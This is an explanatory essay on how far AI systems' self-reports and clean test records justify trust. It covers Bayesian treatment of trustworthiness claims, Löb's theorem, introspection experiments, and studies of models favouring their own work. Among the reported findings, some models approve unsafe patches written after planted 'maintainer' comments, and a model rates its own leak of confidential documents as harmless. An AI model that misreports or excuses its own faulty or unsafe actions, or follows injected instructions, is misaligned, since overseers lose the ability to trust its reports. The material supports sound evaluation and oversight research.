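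In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) objects to treating AI systems as believable on other subjects but not on their own inner states. People accept a chatbot's statements about the Battle of Hastings, argue with it and expect it to correct its mistakes, but when it says it finds a problem interesting, they dismiss the statement without examining it. Petruzella thinks this resembles prejudice, because people reject the statement for coming from a machine before they have considered the evidence.

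The main objection Petruzella discusses is that we have good reason to trust a model's factual answers more than its reports about its inner states. Historians studied the Battle of Hastings, their work went into the training data, and the model's answers draw on it. The training data describes human feelings, so no such route leads from a model's inner states to its reports about them. Petruzella replies that we accept people's reports of pain without tracing such a route, and that we trust a model's factual answers mainly because we can check them, not because we have traced their origins.

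That last point seems to count against his own position. If an AI system earns trust by being checked, it makes sense to trust it more on subjects where people have checked its answers. But Petruzella is right that a missing record is no reason to refuse to look for evidence. And claims about trustworthiness are easier to check than claims about feelings, because an agent that wrongly calls its changes safe will eventually break something.

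### Why an admission can count for more than a reassurance

How much a self-report should change a person's mind depends on how often trustworthy and untrustworthy systems would produce it. Suppose that before asking, she thinks it 90 per cent likely that a system is trustworthy. Suppose also that 99 per cent of trustworthy systems say "I am trustworthy" when asked, as do 95 per cent of untrustworthy ones, and that the rest admit to being untrustworthy. Out of 1,000 such systems, the answers would be:

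| | Claim to be trustworthy | Admit to being untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 900 trustworthy systems | 891 | 9 |
| 100 untrustworthy systems | 95 | 5 |

Of the 986 systems that claim to be trustworthy, 891 are, so the claim raises the probability that a system is trustworthy from 90 per cent to about 90.4 per cent. Of the 14 that say they are untrustworthy, 9 are trustworthy, so saying this lowers the probability to about 64 per cent.

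The same calculation can be written with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The odds after hearing a statement are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often trustworthy systems make that statement than untrustworthy ones do:

After a claim: 9 × (0.99 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 9.4, or about 90.4 per cent

After an admission: 9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.05) = 1.8, or about 64 per cent

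Nearly every system claims to be trustworthy, so the claim does little to separate the good from the bad. An admission of untrustworthiness can be more informative because, although rare in both groups, it is five times as common among untrustworthy systems. The developer is unlikely to get one, however, since only 14 systems in 1,000 would make it. Most of those 14 would be trustworthy, so an admission is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the system is untrustworthy.

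Asking a system again whether it can be trusted adds almost no evidence, because a system that has claimed to be trustworthy once will probably do so again whether or not it is. Someone who asked ten times and mistakenly treated each reassurance as independent evidence would end up about 93 per cent confident that the system was trustworthy.

Barnett shows that praise of oneself can be weaker evidence than praise of others even when the speaker isn't vain. He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be either. If he tells her that another islander is a knight, and she had thought that 50 per cent likely, she should now think it 75 per cent likely. If he tells her that he is a knight himself, she should think it only 67 per cent likely. Out of 100 such islanders, all 50 knights would claim to be knights,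 but so would 25 of the fools, and 50 out of 75 is two-thirds. His word about himself is weaker evidence because a fool who is wrong about himself always calls himself a knight, while a fool who is wrong about someone else may instead call a knight a fool. An islander who calls himself a fool must be telling the truth, because no knight would say it.

A source that systematically misleads is worse than one that guesses. Suppose Carol thinks a speaker is equally likely to be always right, right half the time or always wrong. If the speaker claims to be always right, the probabilities become 40, 20 and 40 per cent. Carol has learned that the speaker is probably not guessing, but the chance that the next answer is correct is still 50 per cent. The same applies to an AI system that might be deceiving its users, since a deceptive system would claim to be trustworthy as readily as an honest one.

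Training can change how often both kinds of system make such claims, because developers can reward a model for sounding reassuring, for admitting its limits or for assessing itself accurately. Petruzella calls the resulting problem a "credibility trap". If a company trains a system to deny being conscious, the system's denials may show only that the training worked. The same is true of claims to be conscious and expressions of uncertainty. He also criticises people who dismiss a system's claims to have feelings as products of training but accept its denials. Developers should apply the same caution to a system's statements about its reliability, including its admissions of weakness.

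The effect of training depends on whether it changes trustworthy and untrustworthy systems in the same way. The table below gives invented figures for several kinds of training, again starting from a probability of 90 per cent.

| Effect of training | Trustworthy systems that claim to be so | Untrustworthy systems that claim to be trustworthy | Probability after a claim | Probability after an admission |
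|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99% | 95% | 90.4% | 64.3% |
| All systems reassure | 100% | 100% | 90% | No admissions |
| All systems are equally modest | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Only trustworthy systems become modest | 70% | 95% | 86.9% | 98.2% |
| Systems learn to assess themselves accurately | 99% | 40% | 95.7% | 13.0% |

If only trustworthy systems learn to be modest, a system's admission that it may be untrustworthy becomes reassuring, and a claim to be trustworthy becomes slightly worrying. If developers train all systems to be modest, these admissions no longer help users tell which systems are trustworthy.

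Petruzella says that no training leaves a system's testimony untainted. Training does always influence the answer, but the answer can still be worth something. In the last row of the table, training has made self-reports far more informative than they were. To reward accurate self-assessments, the trainers would need cases in which they already knew how well the system had performed. Even then, the system might learn to be accurate only about the kinds of work the trainers can check.

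A user also needs outside information. To find the percentages for a real system, somebody must identify trustworthy and untrustworthy systems without relying on what they say about themselves, then count their answers.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

In 1955, Martin Löb published a precise result in mathematical logic about formal systems that vouch for themselves. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference written so exactly that a computer can check any proof. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel had shown how to represent proofs as numbers, which lets a system like Peano arithmetic express statements about what it can prove.

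Let T be a formal system that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. For any sentence P, write □P for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "T has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is then:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The sentence □P → P means that if T has a proof of P, then P is true. Anyone who trusts T will accept this for every P, but Löb showed that T can prove it only when T can already prove P.

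If T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it does not prove that 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it then cannot prove "if T has a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. It can't even prove that it is consistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Suppose that T proves □P → P.

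1. By Gödel's method, there is a sentence S for which T proves that S is equivalent to □S → P. In effect, S means "if T has a proof of S, then P".
2. T can prove □S → □P. A proof of S would give T a proof of □S → P. T could also check the proof of S and so prove □S. Together these would give it a proof of P.
3. Since T proves □P → P, it follows that T proves □S → P.
4. This is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
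5. T can check its proof of S, so it also proves □S.
6. From □S → P and □S, T proves P.

Even if a system could certify itself in this way, the certificate would be worthless, because an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including the sentence that all its theorems are true. Any system covered by Löb's theorem that proves its own soundness is inconsistent.

The theorem does not stop anyone else from trusting the system. Set theory can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, although this leaves open why anyone should trust set theory. Mathematicians have also used Peano arithmetic for more than a century without finding a contradiction, which is a more ordinary kind of evidence.

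Trusting an agent because of its track record does not conflict with Löb's theorem. A developer who has checked 1,000 of an agent's changes and found two faulty ones may conclude that its error rate is low. That is a weaker claim than a proof that the agent will never be wrong, and the evidence comes from her own checks rather than from inside the agent. Löb's theorem also gives no direct reason to reject an agent's self-report, because a language model is not a formal system of the kind Löb studied and has not derived "this change is safe" from axioms.

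Whether a source can vouch for itself matters for a hypothetical kind of AI system that acts only on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action will serve its goals. Suppose this agent is deciding whether to build a successor that works the same way. It cannot foresee every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves about its actions will be true. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem rules out such a proof.

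The agent could build a successor that uses a weaker system, since a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor would then need a still weaker successor, and each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline. They acknowledged that these only partly solved the puzzle, and left open how agents that reason with probabilities should decide whether to modify themselves.

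Scott Garrabrant and colleagues approached self-trust through probability in *Logical Induction* (2016). They designed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and revises those probabilities as it computes longer. They treat each probability as a price. At a probability of 0.7, a trader can pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

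Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm comes to trust its own later judgements. Roughly, supposing that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives that statement at least about 90 per cent. If it regularly failed to, a trader could profit from the difference between its present and later prices. The approximation improves as the algorithm runs.

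This is only a partial answer to the problem that Löb's theorem creates. The algorithm's confidence in its future conclusions is justified, but it has not proved that all of them will be true. The guarantee concerns the long run and applies to mathematical statements, not to whether a system is honest with the people who use it. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues could prove that its confidence is justified because they had specified exactly how it works. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, so the case for believing what a model reports about itself has to come from comparing those reports with how it performs.

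## How well AI systems judge themselves

A coding agent might be able to judge its own work better than an outside reviewer can. When it settles on a one-hour login session, its network computes far more than appears in the forty lines of code it writes, and some of that might bear on whether the choice was right. For example, the agent may have almost chosen a one-month session. An engineer cannot see this by reading the finished code. If the agent's reports drew on such information, the developer could learn something from them that no outside reviewer could provide.

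An accurate self-report does not show that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use and an outsider cannot. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can correctly call itself a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, simply because it learned to do so in training. To rule this out, researchers usually give an outsider the same evidence and check whether the model still does better.

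### Confidence in an answer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. But even perfect calibration may not help users decide which answers to check, because a model that is right 80 per cent of the time could be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer 80 per cent confidence.

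A second measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1. Random scores give 0.5, and so does scoring every answer the same, such as "80 per cent" every time.

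*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with showing that language models can accurately estimate whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are correct. Later research examined whether this requires self-knowledge. For *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In one comparison, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. In another, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness. The researchers also trained a general predictor on the past answers of several models. In tests on two models, its confidence differed from the actual success rate by no more than about 2 percentage points on average.

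Ashuach and colleagues suspected that such comparisons hide a real difference. The three main models they studied, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. When two models mostly succeed on the same questions, anything that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's.

The team recorded each model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, after it had read a question but before it answered. They then trained simple classifiers to predict from these numbers whether a given model would answer correctly. One classifier used that model's own activations, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. Over all the questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But when the team looked only at questions that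 one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and none in mathematics. One plausible reason is that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a maths problem can be detected from any model's activations.

Even the factual advantage came from a classifier that researchers built, not from anything the model wrote. A network can contain a signal about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

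A confidence score can be useful even if the agent has no privileged access to itself. If the agent's scores are accurate for changes to login pages, the developer can use them to decide which changes to read first. These results weaken only the case for giving the scores extra weight because they come from the agent itself.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Felix Binder and colleagues devised a direct test of privileged access in 2024. They trained one model on records of its own behaviour and a second on the same records, then asked both what the first model would do in new situations. The first model predicted itself better, which suggested that it drew on something beyond the records. However, Ashuach and colleagues note that this advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently extend to unfamiliar ones.

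In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the test to study whether a model can tell which details of a request affected its response, a question that matters more to the developer. Lumbroso's proposed record depends on this ability because the agent must state what would have made it choose differently.

The team began with odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. The team used many such experiments to build a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent,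 and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points.

After training, two Qwen models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion, became much better at answering these questions about themselves. They improved even on conversations from a source not used in training. But they did not clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the same conversations. For Binder's test, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that either had privileged access to its own behavior. Both models are small, and the result may not hold for large ones.

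The team also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do but misled stronger ones, because their confident, specific claims were often false. A developer can avoid the problem by rerunning the agent on an altered brief, as Lumbroso suggests.

### Noticing its own internal states

Lindsey altered models' activations to test whether the models could detect events inside their own networks. To find a pattern of activations that represented a particular word, he recorded a model's activations as it processed a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

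An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and if it reported an injected thought and named it correctly before mentioning the word in any other way. Without the last condition, a model could write a sentence about bread and infer from it that someone had injected "bread".

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, neither model reported one. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so it had not simply become more agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

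With these success rates, a model's report of an injection is strong evidence, but its denial is weak evidence. Suppose a researcher injects a thought in 50 of 100 trials, and the model detects 20 per cent of the injections with no false alarms. It will correctly report 10 injections and deny an injection in the other 90 trials, 40 of which did contain one. A denial therefore lowers the chance of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent.

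Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a report can draw on internal states and still mislead. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it did not belong. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. He then repeated the experiment but also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that came before the word, and the model called the word intentional. Its report drew on its earlier activations, as an introspective report should, but Lindsey had altered them.

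In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest models whose parameters are public. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent, depending on where in the network they injected the pattern. Llama 3.1 405B showed the same gap. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. If it had partly recognised the concepts, its wrong guesses should have been related to them. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

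The control questions weaken even that conclusion. For injections at many points in the network, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these false claims, so it did detect some injections, but a test without such controls would have overstated this ability.

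Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strongly affects these results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B before post-training claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. The post-trained version made no false claims but detected only 10.8 per cent of weak injections. When the researchers suppressed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. Post-training had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts, even when its network had registered the injection.

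In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models' internal probabilities reflected injections that their answers denied. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models answered "no." In the middle of the network, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more probable relative to "no" than it was without an injection, but the later layers suppressed this increase.

### Training models to report faults

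If models leave out things they could report, developers might train them to be more forthcoming. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI have tried this with "confessions", in which a model reports faults in its own output. Researchers have also studied self-reports of habits that models acquire in training. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky choices could describe this tendency when asked. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also uses self-reports to uncover hidden behaviour.

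The value of a model's confessions depends on how many of its real faults it confesses to and how often it confesses to faults in sound work. As an invented example, suppose that an agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and confesses to faults in 80 per cent of the faulty changes and 4 per cent of the sound ones. It would flag 40 faulty changes and 38 sound ones. Of the 922 changes it did not flag, 10 would be faulty, or about 1.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all the changes. An agent this accurate would save its reviewers a great deal of work.

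Training has to reward an honest confession even when it exposes bad work, since otherwise the agent would earn more reward by not confessing. Confessions, like other self-assessments, also need checking against faults found independently.

### Do models favour their own answers?

When the agent reviews its forty lines, it may favour them because it wrote them. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that this recognition was correlated with preferring that text. Their tests used summaries of news articles.

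A model that prefers its own work is not biased if the work is better, so later studies looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse and a vote for it was a mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is still not enough. A model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and it would then vote for wrong answers no matter who wrote them. Their control works as follows:

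1. The judge and a second model answer the same question. The researchers keep the question if the judge's answer is wrong and the second model's is right.
2. The judge compares the two answers, once in each order. The researchers record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. They find a third model that also got the question wrong, and put its wrong answer in place of the judge's.
4. The judge makes the comparison again, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for the third model's wrong answer.
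5. They subtract the second probability from the first. The difference is the extra support that the judge gives a wrong answer when the answer is its own.

For tasks such as translation, where answers are better or worse instead of right or wrong, other models decide which is better.

On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62 per cent of the vote and other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent, so only about 19 points came from a preference for its own answers. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B favoured other models' wrong answers, giving them 31 per cent and its own 19 per cent.

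Averaged over 50 combinations of judge and task, the control removed 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference. Averaging the reductions in the paper's results table confirms that this is the share removed, although the abstract reads as though it is the share that remained. The average includes reductions of more than 100 per cent for judges that were harsher on themselves, and capping those at 100 lowers the average to about 85 per cent. The average also leaves out four comparisons based on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. In those, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' inferior summaries.

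The judge still showed a statistically significant preference for its own wrong answers in 28 of the 54 comparisons, and larger models tended to show more of it. The largest preference was 23 points, for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU.

The control matters to the developer mainly because it helps her choose a remedy. A judge that gives its own wrong answers 62 per cent of the vote is a poor reviewer whatever the cause. If favouritism were the only cause, she could solve the problem by having another model do the review. But if the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, another model of similar ability may do no better, especially if it makes the same mistakes.

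### The same work in a different place

A coding agent usually writes one patch and is then asked whether it is any good; it rarely chooses between two finished patches. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with ten models (by the paper's count) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

One study compared a model's ratings of the same work in three conditions. In the baseline condition, a user pastes the work into a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" condition, the work appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produces the work and rates it in a single response. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the work more favourably in the last two conditions than in the baseline.

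For one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers ran each project's own tests to find out which patches worked. The paper illustrates the results with GPT-5's patches:

| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC | Random pairs out of 100 in which the broken patch wins |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
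| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

The right-hand column counts a tie as half a win. The bias raised GPT-5's ratings of broken patches, where a reviewer is most needed, more than its ratings of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

In a second test, on security, the researchers planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and asked for something unsafe, such as an insecure way of running commands. They kept the patches in which a model had followed these instructions, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's changes are unsafe, and each unsafe change that gets through causes a loss of 100. If a reviewer approves 10 per cent of the unsafe changes, the expected loss is 0.5 per change. If the reviewer approves 50 per cent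 of them, the expected loss is 2.5.

The largest shifts came in a simulation where a model with access to company email could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

Khullar and colleagues found large shifts in a model's ratings of insecure patches only when the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. When they presented the patches in a new conversation and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. This fits what Roytburg and colleagues found, since their judges also read their own answers as material to compare and mostly showed little favouritism. These results also mean that a developer cannot remove the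 bias by telling the agent that somebody else wrote the code if the code is still in the agent's own earlier message.

The bias was also usually much weaker when the patch came from a different model. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the researchers presented them as Sonnet's own earlier work. A company that tests its reviewing model on a fixed collection of other models' code could therefore see excellent results and then deploy a reviewer that performs worse on code it wrote itself.

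Nobody yet knows what causes the bias. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce it. Every model showed the bias in some settings but not all, and it was weaker and less consistent when models answered questions or judged essays. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in an hours-long coding session is unknown.

The remedy they suggest takes little effort. The developer can copy the patch into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. Teams have some reason to stay in the original conversation, because a follow-up question is easier to set up and can reuse earlier computation. Confessions have the same problem, since the model is again assessing work it has just produced.

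### Which self-judgements a developer can use

For the forty lines, the best-supported form of self-judgement is a rating the agent gives in a new conversation, after someone has tested such ratings on the agent's own patches. GPT-5 separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly under these conditions. Its ratings may still be unreliable on faults the tests would miss, such as a month-long login session caused by misreading the request.

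The agent's confidence scores can help in the same way once someone has compared them with results on similar changes. Its explanation of a choice is weaker evidence, and the developer can rerun the agent instead of relying on it. If a model such as Opus 4.1 reports something unusual in its own processing, the developer has a reason to investigate, but a report that everything is normal should give her almost no reassurance.

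These findings may not hold for a new model. Post-training alone changed Gemma3-27B's self-reports, so a company that updates its agent has to measure the agent's self-assessments again.

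## What passing tests shows

A company could ignore everything its coding agent writes about itself and look only at whether the agent's changes work. If 3,000 trial changes have all worked, the company seems to have good reason to accept the next one, even though nobody can follow the computation that produced it. Some philosophers think a good record can justify belief in an opaque system, provided people compile the record properly. The company can calculate how low a failure rate its record supports, but the result is less reassuring than 3,000 successes might suggest.

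### The case for believing an opaque system

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation even if nobody can follow the computation. Koskinen faults their proposal for leaving out responsibility.

Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. After a good cup from a reliable machine, the next cup is more likely to be good than after a lucky cup from an unreliable one. The drinker does not need to know how the machine works.

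Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. If dose-AI is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right, though none of them can trace how it arrived at the figure. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it.
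2. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs, whatever happens inside it.
3. Evidence from outside a system can show that it has this tendency.
4. So a person can have good reason to believe the output of a system whose workings nobody can follow.

Goldman's theory does not require the third step, because the process only has to be reliable and nobody needs evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who uses a method to establish that a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons for trusting that method. Under this requirement, Roxanne could not conclude that her fuel gauge works, because she had no reason to trust her way of checking it.

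The evidence comes from what Durán and Formanek call sources of reliability, and later papers call reliability indicators. They list four, which a company could apply to its coding agent roughly as follows:

| Indicator | What it involves | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that a program correctly carries out its mathematical model, and comparing its results with the world | Running the agent's changes to see whether customers can log in |
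| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether differently built models give the same result | Giving the same request to agents built on other models |
| History of implementations | Learning from what has worked and failed before | Looking up which jobs earlier agents got wrong |
| Expert knowledge | Using the judgement of people who know the field | Asking a security engineer to assess a sample of changes |

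Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger evidence than expert opinion, partly because both draw on mathematics. But by verification they mean comparing a program with the mathematical model it should implement, and nobody has written such a model of good programming for a coding agent. The case for trusting a language model therefore depends more on validation, which means testing it, than the case for trusting a simulation does.

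High test scores are not enough to show that a system can be trusted. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions, and the network reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of pictures.

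Durán objects that nothing connects those facial features to any account of what crime is or why people commit it. A network could separate these two collections of photographs very well and still be unable to pick out a criminal in the street. (He misreads the AUROC score as meaning that the network classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly, but his objection does not depend on this.) He therefore sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, the use of sound scientific knowledge, and acceptance by communities that have tested and debated the system.

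### Objections and replies

Durán and Formanek admit one gap. A simulation that uses random numbers is untrustworthy if its random-number generator is faulty, so belief in the results depends on a chain of reliable processes, and they do not say where the chain ends. For the coding agent, it can end with an engineer who opens the login page and sees whether it works. The problem is more serious for a simulation of something nobody can observe. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) asks how the indicators pass their warrant on to the algorithm. He also challenges the idea that reliability can be established without regard to a system's internal features.

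Another objection is that reliability can lapse. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that grades the severity of cancers. One postal district has a toxic factory, so the algorithm rightly grades unclear scans from patients who live there as severe. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still does so, and some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. The mistake is hard to spot because a patient who recovers from a needless operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose it.

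In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma answer that their list of indicators was not meant to be complete, and that each indicator supports trust only to a degree. *Beyond transparency* goes further and allows that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise calls the reasons that reliability provides defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. These replies save the theory, but somebody still has to notice the new information, such as the factory's closure.

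Paul Humphreys objects that reliability cannot depend only on how often a system is right. One egregious error may be reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it is too rare to affect the success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. The engineers had reused part of the guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was too large for the format in which the software stored it.

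In reply, Durán separates random errors from systematic ones. If the algorithm repeats a serious error when run again under similar conditions, the fault is almost certainly systematic, and an indicator must have been inadequate, incorrect or missing. In one such case, the NarxCare software wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. If the error can reasonably be attributed to a random fault, the user was unlucky, and the algorithm can keep its good standing.

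This reply suits programs whose random errors come from stray hardware faults, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different code each time. If an agent deleted customer records once in every 1,000 runs, a second run would probably not repeat the deletion, and its owners might blame the first one on bad luck. The better answer to Humphreys is to count the size of the loss as well as the frequency of error, as the rule for when to check does.

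Having good reason to believe an algorithm's result may not be enough to justify acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that correctly detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first. Véliz and colleagues reply that whether to believe the result and whether to act on it are hard to separate when an algorithm recommends a treatment, since nobody can see what assumptions the recommendation rests on, such as the patient's tolerance for pain. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that even the reliability of such beliefs cannot be assessed without considering the people involved and the ethical stakes.

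### What a clean record rules out

Computational reliabilism asks for a system that is right "most of the time", which is too vague for a company deciding whether to release a product. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failing, and the outcome of one trial does not affect another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A common way to set an upper limit on p is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

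(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is one failure in 1,000. If people use the system ten million times a day, that test record is compatible with up to 10,000 failures daily.

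The record is also compatible with a failure rate of zero. The rule gives the highest rate compatible with the record, not the rate anyone should expect. Strictly, it also doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, although someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would conclude almost exactly that.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible in 10 million uses |
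|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

To rule out more than one failure a day, the company would need a number of failure-free trials equal to three days of customer use. The rare, serious errors that worry Humphreys are therefore likely to appear first among customers. An agent that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and would fail about 1,000 times a day once customers were using it.

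Smaller jobs need much less testing. In the earlier example, a perfect check of the login change was worth doing when the error rate was above 1 per cent. About 300 trials without an error are enough to rule out a rate that high.

### How 3,000 trials can amount to 30

The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent, and tests of AI models often are not. Suppose a company writes 30 test situations and has a language model reword each one 100 times. If the agent handles every rewording of a situation in the same way, the 3,000 results contain only 30 independent pieces of evidence. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1 to about 10 per cent, or up to a million failures a day.

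Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it. This is sensible engineering, but repairing a model until it passes a set of tests partly fits the model to those tests.

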